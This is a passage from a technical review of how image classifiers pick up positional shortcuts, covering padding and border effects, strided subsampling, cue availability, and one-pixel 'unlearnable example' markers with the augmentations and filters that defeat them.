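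They then count how many times the filter touches the pixel at position a. For a row at least 4k + 1 pixels long, the counts are

valid: C(a) = min(a, 2k + 1, n − a + 1)

same: C(a) = min(a + k, 2k + 1, n − a + k + 1)

full: C(a) = 2k + 1

For the five-pixel row and a filter of width 3, this gives:

| Convolution | Number of outputs | Filter applications at positions 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 3 | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
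| Same, zero padding | 5 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| Same, circular padding | 5 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Full, zero padding | 7 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 |

Under valid convolution, only one of the filter's three weights is applied to an end pixel. Most modern networks use same convolution with zero padding, which reduces this imbalance but doesn't remove it. Full convolution removes it by keeping the outputs beyond the image border. In the worked example, it keeps the impulse that shifts from position 5 to position 6.

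The count applies to a single layer. In a deep network with biases, the frame of zeros can still become detectable in later layers, so experiments are needed to determine whether full convolution removes location information in practice.

### How far from the border location stays readable

A network with one layer can solve Kayhan and van Gemert's corner task, which is to distinguish top left from bottom right. Their network used a single 5×5 filter, zero padding, a function that sets negative values to zero, and global maximum pooling, and it classified every image correctly.

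One suitable filter would have a negative weight at its centre and a positive weight for the pixel diagonally above and to the left. For a bright patch on a black canvas, it responds strongly just beyond the patch's lower right corner. That position is inside the image when the patch is at the top left of the canvas, but outside it when the patch touches the bottom right corner, so there is no output there.

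To find out how far the effect reaches, Kayhan and van Gemert shrank 3,000 ImageNet photographs to 56×56 pixels and placed each one on a black 112×112 canvas, once in each of two corners. They then moved the photographs away from the image border by surrounding the canvas with a black frame of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels. They tested BagNet-33, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. BagNet-33 is a residual network whose receptive field is limited to 33×33 pixels, while the other two have much larger receptive fields. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block.

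All three could classify location near the border, but BagNet-33 failed far from it. ResNet-18 still succeeded with a frame of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224×224 image is more than 112 pixels from a border, so the border can influence every part of such an image.

Training affected how far from the border networks could classify location. Networks with random, frozen convolutional weights could do so only fairly close to the border. Frozen networks that had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs could do so from further away, and networks trained from scratch on the location task could do so from the furthest away. The frozen ImageNet networks are the most relevant to ordinary classifiers, because their filters carried location information without being trained to output it. The networks trained from scratch show what convolution permits when location is the only cue, whereas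 a network exposed to a positional shortcut can also learn the object.

### The Red-Green task

Kayhan and van Gemert designed a task in which a network can learn either the left-to-right order of two coloured blocks or their height in the image. Each image is 32×32 pixels and black apart from a red and a green block, both 4×4 pixels. Red is to the left of green in the first class and to the right in the second. During training, the blocks are near the top of the image in the first class and near the bottom in the second.

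The network had four convolutional layers and global maximum pooling. The researchers trained it on 2,000 images, ten times for each type of convolution. They tested it on 1,000 matched images and 1,000 swapped images, which were identical except that the two classes had exchanged heights.

| Convolution | Matched accuracy | Swapped accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Same, zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
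| Same, circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full, zero padding | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Random guessing would score 50 per cent here, so a score of 8.4 per cent means that the network with the usual kind of convolution classified nearly every swapped image by the height of the blocks. In the simple model of cue use introduced earlier, the gap of 91.4 points is the share of images on which location decided the answer. The network with valid convolution, which treats the end pixels most unequally, relied on height almost completely. With full convolution or circular padding, the gap is zero.

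This experiment is the clearest evidence that convolutional networks with global pooling take positional shortcuts because of how they treat borders. It changes only the border handling, uses a swapped test set, and repeats the training. It also rules out a strong form of the claim that convolution makes location hard to learn. Networks that could use both cues relied on location, and those that had to use colour order did worse, so height must have been the easier rule for this network.

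That is weaker evidence about other tasks, because colour order is an awkward cue. Both classes contain the same colours, so the network has to relate two blocks. A clearly written digit is a much better alternative to a marker's location than colour order is. Circular padding makes even colour order ambiguous, because the row wraps around and a red block to the left of a green one is also to its right. This may be why the network with circular padding scored only 73.7 per cent.

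### Full convolution on shifted images and small datasets

If ordinary networks learn accidental links between location and class, full convolution should help when objects appear in unfamiliar places. Kayhan and van Gemert trained four residual networks on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, then shifted the test photographs diagonally by up to 64 pixels. They also measured consistency, which is how often a network gives the same answer for two different shifts of the same photograph.

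| Network | Accuracy, same | Accuracy, full | Consistency, same | Consistency, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.4% | 82.7% | 86.4% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 85.7% | 87.6% | 90.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.4% | 87.9% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-101 | 87.0% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 91.7% |

The gains are real but small, and they shrink in the deeper networks. The remaining inconsistency must have other causes, and strided subsampling is an obvious candidate.

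Training set size made a bigger difference. With 50 photographs for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ResNet-50 reached 26.4 per cent accuracy with same convolution and 31.1 per cent with full convolution. With the complete training set, the two methods were about equally accurate. On UCF101, a collection of 13,000 short videos of human actions, full convolution raised the accuracy of a 34-layer network from 37.0 to 46.9 per cent. This pattern fits a positional shortcut, because in a small sample some classes will happen to appear more often in one part of the frame, and these coincidences fade as the sample grows.

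However, full convolution also produces larger feature maps, so the comparison does not separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of removing location information. ResNet-50 took 15 per cent longer to train with full convolution. The evidence from photographs is therefore weaker than the evidence from the coloured blocks, where swapping the location isolated the cause.

### Reading position out of frozen networks

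In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze the weights of VGG16 and ResNet-152, both already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They then trained one small convolutional layer, without padding, to turn the frozen feature maps into a fixed map of position. In the horizontal version, the target values rise steadily from the left edge to the right edge, whatever the photograph shows. The layer can produce this map only if the features contain some information about where each unit lies.

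They scored the maps by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted values put the pixels in the right order and about 0 if the predictions are unrelated to the true positions. Trained directly on photographs, the small layer scored 0.01 for horizontal position. It scored 0.74 with features from VGG16 and 0.93 with features from ResNet-152. On plain white images, which have no scenery that could reveal position, the scores were 0.87 and 0.99 respectively.

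Later layers contained more of this information. When one stage of VGG16 was used at a time, the score rose from 0.10 at the first stage to 0.66 at the fifth. The later stages have more channels, which could explain some of the rise, but the score still rose from 0.61 to 0.66 between the fourth and fifth stages, which both have 512 channels. One would expect a gradual rise if the signal starts at the borders and each layer carries it a little further inwards.

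Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the score from 0.74 to 0.38. The network had learned its weights with padding, so removing it could also have disrupted the features in other ways. In a follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by training a separate five-layer network for each type of padding. Reflect padding fills the frame with a mirror image of the pixels near the edge, and replicate padding repeats the edge pixel. Partial convolution uses zeros but scales up the sum to compensate for them. The second target in the table is a bright blob in the middle of the image.

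| Padding | Horizontal position | Central blob |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Partial convolution | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Circular | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Replicate | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Reflect | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| None | 0.20 | 0.43 |

Zero padding carried the most information about position. Circular padding carried some, which Islam and colleagues attributed to the abrupt change where opposite sides of a photograph meet. The correlations without padding may arise because people tend to put the subject of a photograph in the middle.

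These results seem to contradict those of Kayhan and van Gemert. In their Red-Green task, networks without padding relied most on location, but here those networks contain the least information about it. Full convolution removed the reliance on location in that task, yet Islam and colleagues found that padding with two rings of zeros, which amounts to full convolution for a 3×3 filter, made position easier to read than padding with one ring.

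The read-out experiment tests whether a layer can recover each unit's location from that unit and its neighbours. Without padding, every unit applies the same function to a window of real pixels, so only the image content can indicate location. Adding more zeros makes the border easier to detect. The Red-Green network instead pools over all units, and its output changes when content near an edge contributes to fewer of them. Valid convolution makes those contributions most unequal, and full convolution equalises them. For a classifier with global pooling, the Red-Green experiment is closer to measuring what a positional shortcut needs. A high read-out score shows that the features contain location information, but the classifier may not use it.

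Recent work on image generation supports the account that location information starts at the borders. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, often with convolutional networks. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that a noisy pixel almost never equals exactly zero. A window containing exact zeros must therefore lie at a border, and the arrangement of the zeros narrows down where. *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation* (2025) likewise describes position information as strongest near the edges of the feature maps and weaker towards the centre.

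The same effect may be useful. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a convolutional network that plans flight paths for drones. The planning depends on which direction each part of the image covers. Removing an explicit transformation that supplied this direction barely reduced performance, which the paper attributes to position information leaking in through zero padding.

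### What survives global pooling

The read-out experiments used feature maps that kept their spatial layout. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye*, tested whether location information survives global average pooling. They placed a CIFAR-10 photograph in one cell of a black 3×3, 5×5 or 7×7 grid and trained a ResNet-18 to identify the cell containing the photograph. The last convolutional layer had one channel per cell, and each channel's average served directly as the score for that cell.

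The network identified the cell correctly every time, on all three grids and with zero, reflect and replicate padding. The channel that responded therefore carried the location through the pooling, as in the five-pixel example. The three types of padding gave identical results because, on a black canvas, reflecting or repeating the edge pixels mostly produces more black. The types differ only when the photograph is close to a border. All three also keep the output the same size as the input, so content can still be lost at the edge.

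As a control, the researchers built a version that shuffles the pooled channels at random before a final linear layer. They also trained both versions to recognise the object in the photograph. With zero padding, the results were:

| Grid | Location, normal | Location, shuffled | Object, normal | Object, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 100% | 78.8% | 82.6% | 73.6% |
| 5×5 | 100% | 37.8% | 82.4% | 72.2% |
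| 7×7 | 100% | 21.4% | 82.1% | 69.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that location depends on channel order and that object identity largely does not. The first claim is well supported, since shuffling the channels greatly reduced location accuracy on the larger grids. The contrast with objects is less secure. The object task always has ten classes, while the location task has 9, 25 or 49, depending on the grid, and a shuffled code has to distinguish all of them. On the 3×3 grid, where the numbers of classes are almost equal, the shuffled network did better on location than on objects. The two tasks also used different learning rates and training lengths.

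The group also tested two networks that had not been trained to report location. They could decode the cell from a frozen ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, using one added layer followed by global pooling. They then looked for signs that a network uses such information, in a model that labels every pixel of a street scene. They ranked its 2,048 final channels by how much each one's average changed when they mirrored the image. Switching off the top 500 lowered the model's score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 74.0 to 64.7 per cent. Switching off 500 random channels lowered it to 70.5 per cent. The model evidently depends on the top-ranked channels, but location is often legitimate evidence when labelling street scenes, because the road is usually at the bottom.

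Removing location information can even hurt performance. On the same kind of street scenes, Islam and colleagues found in their padding study that a model scored 74.0 per cent with zero padding and 69.1 per cent without padding. In texture recognition, where position should not matter, ResNet-50 scored 85.0 per cent on one dataset with reflect padding, 81.7 per cent with zero padding and 76.3 per cent with no padding. Padding therefore has benefits unrelated to location. An experimenter who removes it to block a positional shortcut may also make the objects harder to recognise, which would make the network relatively more likely to learn the location rule.

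### Flattened feature maps

Networks that flatten their feature maps can detect location without using image borders, because the layer after flattening has separate weights for each position. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025), which studies physical systems whose laws are the same at every grid point, gives this as a reason to put global pooling before the first fully connected layer.

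Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, measured how much the choice of head matters for photographs. They trained different heads on a VGG16 with pretrained convolutional layers, using 60,000 photographs from 160 ImageNet classes. They then shifted the test photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction, filling the gaps with copies of the photograph to avoid black bars.

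Averaged over all shifts, a network with a flattened head was 9 percentage points less accurate than on centred photographs. The loss was 6 points with a global pooling head and 5 with pooled features from several depths of the network. A version that added pooled features but kept the flattened ones also lost 9 points. Flattening therefore makes a trained classifier more sensitive to location, though the difference on ordinary photographs is only a few points.

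A marker experiment is likely to show a larger difference, because the marker's location predicts the class perfectly and a flattened head can reduce its training loss by using it. Liu and colleagues used a flattened head in the network that recovered a pixel's coordinates to within half a pixel.

### Strided subsampling

Subsampling can reveal location even far from any border and with global pooling. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second value of its output. If it keeps positions 1, 3 and 5, the row 0 0 1 0 0 becomes 0 1 0. If the 1 moves one step to the right, the result is 0 0 0. Global maximum pooling then returns 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks* that a convolution with stride s is a convolution with stride 1 followed by a step that keeps the same fixed positions,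 regardless of where the content moves.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, identified subsampling as the source of convolutional networks' sensitivity to small shifts. This subsampling violates the sampling theorem, which requires that a signal not vary too quickly between sample points. Blurring a feature map before subsampling reduces the problem because it spreads a sharp response over neighbouring positions.

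*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) describes a way to remove the sensitivity to shifts that subsampling causes. With a stride of 2 in one dimension, a layer can keep either the odd or the even positions, and a one-pixel shift swaps the two sets. The proposed layer computes both sets and keeps the one with the larger total magnitude, so it selects the same values before and after the shift. The experiments used circular padding to separate subsampling from border effects, and the networks gave the same answer for every shift of an image, even before training. With standard padding the guarantee no longer holds, because small differences at the borders grow from layer to layer and spread across the image.

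Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, trained four residual networks on CIFAR-10, ten times each. With ordinary subsampling, the networks gave consistent answers under shifts in 89 to 92 per cent of cases. Blurring raised this to between 97 and 98 per cent, and both Chaman and Dokmanić's method and the paper's new method reached 100 per cent. The proof for the new method covers only shifts in which content leaving one side of the image re-enters at the other, so the method does not stop networks from reading location from the borders of ordinary images.

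Subsampling gives a network less information about location than borders do. Subsampling by a factor of 4 overall lets a network detect where a marker lies relative to a grid with 4-pixel spacing, but not distinguish between two markers exactly 4 pixels apart. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues observed this repetition when they shifted MNIST digits. In a simple network with pooling windows 2, 3 or 4 pixels wide, accuracy rose and fell with the shift, and recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the window's width. Ten white squares at irregular coordinates could still occupy ten different positions relative to the grid, and the network could learn the shortcut from those positions alone. Similarly, a transformer's patch grid cuts misaligned squares into different fragments.

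A standard ResNet-18 subsamples by a factor of 32, so the alignment of image content with the sampling grid repeats every 32 pixels. This helps to separate the effects of subsampling and image borders in existing experiments. The grid cells of Islam and colleagues are 32 pixels apart, so they all have the same alignment. Subsampling therefore cannot explain the perfect scores, which leaves the borders. In Kayhan and van Gemert's corner task, the two placements are 56 pixels apart, which is not a multiple of 32, so subsampling could have helped ResNet-18 to classify location far from the border. However, networks with random weights lost the ability to classify location as the frame grew. This suggests that they relied on the borders, because a cue from the sampling grid would not weaken with distance from the border.

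The white-square experiment could use the same method. If the squares were spaced by multiples of the network's total stride and kept far enough from the digit that no unit's receptive field covered both, a convolutional network with global pooling could locate them only through the borders. Switching from zero to circular padding should therefore close the gap between matched and swapped accuracy.

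## The case that cue strength and training matter more than architecture

Image borders and position encodings can explain how location affects a classifier's output, but not whether the classifier will use location when the object predicts the class equally well. A third explanation is that training fits whichever predictive cue is easiest to learn, so a classifier of any architecture will rely on a strong enough marker instead of the object. If so, changing the marker or the training method should affect the shortcut more than replacing a convolutional network with a transformer.

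### Predictivity and availability

This explanation needs a definition of "easiest to learn" that doesn't depend on which feature the model ends up using. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the training labels, and availability is how easily a model can extract and use it. If the position of a white square and the handwriting both identify the digit, they are equally predictive, so any preference for one must come from availability.

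To vary the two properties separately, the researchers generated artificial data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut feature z_s and a core feature z_c. Each number tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Its predictivity is the share of examples in which its sign gives the right class. They then mixed both numbers into an input of 100 values:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s makes the shortcut feature larger in the input without making it more predictive of the class. In another experiment, the core feature passed through extra layers of a random nonlinear network, so a model had to undo more steps to recover it.

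When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, fully connected networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied on the shortcut feature even when it was less predictive than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues compared each network with a statistically optimal classifier, so the bias they measured is reliance on the shortcut beyond what its predictivity justifies. The bias increased with network depth and was larger in nonlinear networks than in linear ones.

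The researchers also derived a rule for a very wide two-layer network whose units set negative values to zero. Up to a positive factor, the influence of feature 1 minus that of feature 2 is

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ measures how far apart the classes lie on that feature, which determines its predictivity. The feature with the larger product aμ has more influence. A predictivity of 0.9 corresponds to μ ≈ 1.28 and one of 0.85 to μ ≈ 1.04, so amplifying the weaker feature by about a quarter would be enough to reverse the order. The derivation relies on several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size.

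One experiment used images of a circle and a square drawn at random places, with each feature setting the colour of one shape. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle's colour as the circle grew. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network favoured it even though its colour was less predictive than the square's. In photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird or removing parts of the background made networks classify by the bird more often.

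None of these experiments includes a vision transformer or uses location as the cue, so applying their results to positional shortcuts is an extrapolation. Availability is also hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several competing definitions, such as how well a linear model can read a feature before training and how briefly the feature can be described. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are not fully separate in practice. And if the only evidence that a cue is available is that networks use it, the claim that networks use the most available cue is true by definition.

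Availability also depends on the network. A position embedding makes a marker's location more available to a transformer, and a flattened head does the same for a convolutional network. The weaker version of the first explanation, that convolution makes location harder to extract, is therefore a claim about availability. The third explanation adds the claim that differences between markers and training methods matter more than differences between architectures.

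### Choosing one pixel per class

Much of the evidence that cue strength and training matter more than architecture comes from work on protecting photographs from unauthorised use. Researchers make "unlearnable examples", images that look normal but cause a network trained on them to perform badly on ordinary images. Earlier methods typically made faint changes across the whole image. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that linear models easily fit such changes and proposed that the changes work as shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reduced the change to a single pixel, with the same location and colour in every training image of a class.

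For each class k, they search over locations p and colours ξ. They consider only colours whose red, green and blue values are each 0 or 1, the ends of the scale. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 = 1,024 locations, and there are eight such colours, which gives 8,192 candidates. Write x_j(p) for the value of colour channel j at location p in image x. Recolouring that pixel changes the image by

D(x) = Σ_j |x_j(p) − ξ_j|

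and the score of a candidate is

G_k(p, ξ) = E_k[D(x)] / Var_k[D(x)]

where E_k and Var_k are the average and the variance over the images of class k. The search picks the candidate with the highest score, and Wu and colleagues then recolour that pixel in every training image of the class.

The numerator is larger for a pixel that stands out, and the denominator is smaller for one that stands out by a similar amount in every image. Suppose one candidate changes the images by 2.4 on average with a variance of 0.3, and another changes them by 2.0 with a variance of 0.1. Their scores are 8 and 20, so the search ranks the smaller but steadier change higher.

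The formula uses only images of the class in question, so it does not check whether other classes often have the same colour at the same place or whether two classes receive the same pixel. It uses no neural network, so the search takes about 30 seconds. It also works with few images. When the researchers searched 1 per cent of the training set and applied the resulting pixels to all of it, the trained network's accuracy on clean images was 32.87 per cent, compared with 94.01 per cent without the pixels.

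This marker covers about a thousandth of the image, so it should be very weak if size matters as it did for circles and squares. But it predicts the class perfectly and takes little computation to read. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) fitted a linear classifier directly to pixel values. It correctly classified 53.9 per cent of the ordinary CIFAR-10 training images and 100 per cent of those with the one-pixel marker. However, such a classifier can read location directly, so the result does not show that the marker is equally easy for a convolutional network with global pooling to read.

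### Six architectures near the chance level

Wu and colleagues trained four convolutional networks and two compact vision transformers, which are designed for small datasets. CVT-7-4 cuts the image into patches, while CCT-7-3×1 produces its tokens with a convolutional layer. All six fitted the altered training images almost perfectly, and much faster than they fitted ordinary images. Their accuracy on clean test images was:

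| Network | Trained on ordinary images | Trained with the pixel | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 70.27% | 22.19% | 48.08 |
| CVT-7-4 | 87.46% | 18.21% | 69.25 |
| CCT-7-3×1 | 88.98% | 17.95% | 71.03 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.01% | 15.56% | 78.45 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.10% | 11.45% | 82.65 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 96.08% | 12.76% | 83.32 |

Convolution evidently did not protect these networks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the experiment with similar results. Their ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 94.37 to 15.35 per cent, and that of their vision transformer with 4×4 patches fell from 84.99 to 21.58 per cent.

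The accuracy drops in the last column of the table depend partly on how accurate each model was to begin with, so they do not reliably rank the models by resistance. CVT-7-4 lost 9.20 points less than ResNet-18, but 6.55 of those points arise because it started with lower accuracy. The final scores differ by only 2.65 points, and both are close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. LeNet-5 has the smallest drop largely because it had the least accuracy to lose.

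Differences of a few points at this level of accuracy mean little. Wu and colleagues also trained six WideResNets with 0.37 million to 145.84 million parameters, and the networks' clean accuracies ranged from 14.74 to 21.75 per cent with no consistent trend by size. That spread within one family is wider than the gap between ResNet-18 and either transformer.

The more basic problem is that clean accuracy can't fall much further once a marker determines nearly every answer. Two networks could therefore score about the same here even if only one of them would also rely on a much fainter marker. The experiment supports the claim that a strong marker can dominate the predictions of every architecture tested, but it gives almost no information about which architecture would be affected first as the marker became stronger.

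Differences between networks can also persist beneath similar scores. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved each network repeatedly while training it on marked images, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on 5,000 clean images. Their table of results gives the best accuracy over all the saved versions, which can be compared with the same procedure applied to random, untrained features:

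| Network | Untrained features | Features learned with the pixel | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 35.97% | 47.70% | 11.73 |
| VGG-16 | 35.69% | 39.63% | 3.94 |
| GoogLeNet | 48.08% | 52.02% | 3.94 |
| Vision transformer | 37.40% | 56.04% | 18.64 |

The transformer had learned the most about the objects, although its clean accuracy before retraining was only 21.58 per cent. But the best versions may come from early in training, before the networks relied entirely on the marker, so these figures are weaker evidence of what the finished networks had learned about the objects.

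Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment at 224×224 pixels on 100 ImageNet classes, where the marker is one pixel in 50,176. Accuracy fell from 76.18 to 9.68 per cent for ResNet-18, from 64.26 to 10.38 for ResNet-50 and from 75.14 to 11.48 for DenseNet-121. These scores are close to those for CIFAR-10, but guessing among 100 classes gives 1 per cent, so here the networks kept some ability to recognise objects.

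To check that ResNet-18 was following the pixel and not just failing on clean images that lacked it, Wu and colleagues moved the perturbations between training images and counted how often the network chose the class that the perturbation indicated. It did so for 72.43 per cent of the images, compared with 9.82 per cent, or about chance, for a network trained on ordinary images.

The true figure for an intact marker may be higher. The researchers define a perturbation as the difference between the marked and original images. Adding it to another image changes the right location but generally doesn't reproduce the marker's exact colour, because the underlying pixel is different.

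### Separating location from colour

The one-pixel marker ties both location and colour to the class, so a network could in principle ignore the location. Colour alone cannot distinguish all ten classes, however, because the search uses only eight colours and at least two classes must share one. To measure how much each cue contributes, Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on three further versions of the marker, described in an appendix.

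In the first experiment, each class kept its pixel location from the search, but the pixel's colour was random in every image. In the second, each class had its own colour, drawn from the original eight plus two new ones. The location varied because the researchers recoloured whichever pixel in an image differed most from the class's colour. In the third, they chose one location and one colour per class at random, and repeated the experiment ten times.

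| Marker | Clean accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01% | – |
| Location and colour from the search | 15.56% | 78.45 |
| Location from the search, random colours | 46.22% | 47.79 |
| Fixed colour, varying locations | 85.34% | 8.67 |
| Random location and colour, fixed for each class | 50.67% ± 11.29 | 43.34 |

Location reduced the network's accuracy more than five times as much as colour did, even though the colour-only marker was always placed where it contrasted most with the photograph. The location-only marker had a random colour, which sometimes blended in. However, photographs already contain many dark, bright or strongly coloured pixels, so a colour without a fixed location is a less distinctive signal.

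With random colours, only the location of the pixel identifies the class, as with the white squares. ResNet-18 still lost about half its accuracy, even though it ends in global average pooling. This counts against the strong claim that convolution hides location, and it fits the evidence that convolutional networks can recover location from image borders and subsampling. Wu and colleagues report only clean accuracy for these versions, so part of the drop could come from disruption caused by the missing pixel.

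Location and colour together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects (78.45 points against 56.46). One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues trained with random cropping and mirroring, which can make the pixel locations of two classes overlap if they are only a few positions apart or are near mirror images of each other. The network can then use colour to tell the two classes apart.

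The effect depends heavily on which pixel is chosen. A good choice lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 35 points more than an average one, and the standard deviation across the ten random choices was 11 points. The image-border explanation suggests that pixels near the edge should be among the more effective ones, but the appendix does not break down the runs by location.

The choice of pixel has a 35-point effect, while the best and worst of the six architectures differ by 10.7 points. However, all six architectures scored near the floor, which limits how much they could differ. A fairer comparison would train all six on randomly chosen pixels, where ResNet-18 averages 50.67 per cent and the others have room to differ. The location-only marker would be equally suitable, but without a transformer trained on it, this control can't show whether transformers rely on location more than convolutional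 networks do.

### Why local augmentation weakens a local cue

Augmentation means altering training images at random each time the network sees them. Wu and colleagues tested three forms on ResNet-18. Cutout blanks out a square at a random place. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations, shifts and colour changes. Mixup blends two images and their labels. The researchers compared the one-pixel marker with an earlier method of making unlearnable examples, which adds faint noise across the whole image. The figures are clean test accuracies:

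| Training method | Ordinary images | One pixel | Faint noise everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 15.56% | 19.58% |
| Mixup | 94.75% | 33.13% | 38.18% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% | 25.83% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% | 51.66% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% | 36.26% |

Cutout raised accuracy by 46 points for the pixel but only 6 for the noise. The usual Cutout square for CIFAR-10 is 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image's area. It covers a marker in the middle of the image about a quarter of the time, and less often near the edges. When the square covers the marker, the network can't use the marker's location and can reduce its error only by learning something else about the image. Noise that fills the whole image remains visible outside the square, so the network can still use that shortcut.

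In Hermann and colleagues' terms, Cutout lowers the marker's predictivity while leaving most of the object's intact. RandAugment does this differently. Rotations and shifts move the pixel, resampling can blur it into its neighbours, and colour changes can alter its appearance, but a photographed ship remains recognisable after the same operations.

Extra pixels undo much of the protection:

| Marker pixels per image | Standard | Mixup | Cutout | RandAugment |
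|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.56% | 33.13% | 61.68% | 71.18% |
| 2 | 15.24% | 9.99% | 39.99% | 46.45% |
| 3 | 9.74% | 9.94% | 25.42% | 34.66% |
| 4 | 9.71% | 10.02% | 20.15% | 33.51% |

A Cutout square that covers one pixel of the marker may miss the others, so the shortcut stays available in more of the training images. Strengthening the marker barely lowers accuracy in the standard column because accuracy there is already near its minimum. The drop is clearer in the augmented networks, whose accuracy started higher.

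With the architecture fixed, changing the augmentation changed clean accuracy by up to 64 points. Suhail and colleagues found larger accuracy differences at high learning rates, which also suggests that training matters.

The size of these effects is uncertain because later studies disagree, particularly about Cutout. Qin, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *APBench*, a benchmark of unlearnable examples, report 52.98 per cent accuracy for ResNet-18 trained on the one-pixel data with Cutout. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2024) reports 89.73 per cent for the same marker and augmentation. In all three studies, accuracy is about 15 per cent without Cutout and higher with it, but the size of the gain seems to depend heavily on implementation details.

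### Adversarial training and filters

Adversarial training trains the network on images with small changes chosen to make each one as hard as possible to classify. It usually works well against faint noise. When Wu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, accuracy rose from 19.58 to 83.02 per cent on the noise data but fell from 15.56 to 11.08 per cent on the one-pixel data.

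The limit on how much each pixel can change explains the difference. A change of about 3 per cent can cancel noise of the same size but can't hide a fully red or fully black pixel. Small changes across the whole image do, however, disturb the features that identify the object. Adversarial training can therefore leave the marker intact while making those features harder to learn. Combining adversarial training with RandAugment gave 44.86 per cent, compared with 71.18 per cent for RandAugment alone.

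The researchers then limited the overall size of the change instead, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes over all pixels and channels, so the procedure could put the entire change into one pixel. Clean accuracy rose to 43.26 per cent with a limit of 0.5, 50.29 per cent with 1 and 73.70 per cent with 2. The largest distance between two colours is √3, or about 1.73, so a limit of 2 is enough to overwrite the marker entirely. Training on ordinary images with that limit gave 73.45 per cent, so the marker no longer measurably reduced accuracy.

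Image filters are a simpler way to show the same effect. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes an isolated bright or dark pixel. *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples* reports 86.86 per cent accuracy after this treatment, nearly the same as the 86.64 per cent for ordinary images with the same filter. A mean filter spreads the pixel over its neighbours without removing it, and accuracy stayed at 17.31 per cent, against 49.70 per cent for ordinary images.

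Converting the images to greyscale hardly helped, with accuracy at 16.65 per cent in that study and 19.88 per cent in the benchmark by Qin and colleagues. The network evidently did not depend on the marker's hue, which is consistent with the control, where location mattered far more than colour. Greyscale is an incomplete test, though, because the eight marker colours become different shades of grey, which preserves some information about appearance.

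Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed the marker without knowing where it was. They trained a linear classifier on the marked images for a short time, so that its weights picked out the altered pixels. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of unit length that span those weights, and each column of X is an image, the cleaned images are

X_r = (I − QQᵀ) X

This method subtracts from each image the ten directions that best predict the classes linearly. Trained on the resulting images, ResNet-18 reached 87.94 per cent accuracy and the vision transformer 72.80 per cent. On ordinary images treated in the same way, they reached 90.16 and 74.14 per cent respectively, so removing the easy cue let both architectures learn the objects almost as well as if it had never been there.

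Other defences work well. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) found that simple compression weakens twelve methods of making images unlearnable, and Qin and colleagues reached 78.48 per cent accuracy on the one-pixel data with JPEG compression. In *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026), three defences designed for unlearnable examples gave accuracies between 78.83 and 88.95 per cent. *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) describes a more automatic approach that trains one network until it has learned the shortcut, then learns image transformations that disrupt that shortcut.

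### A marker that stays in one corner

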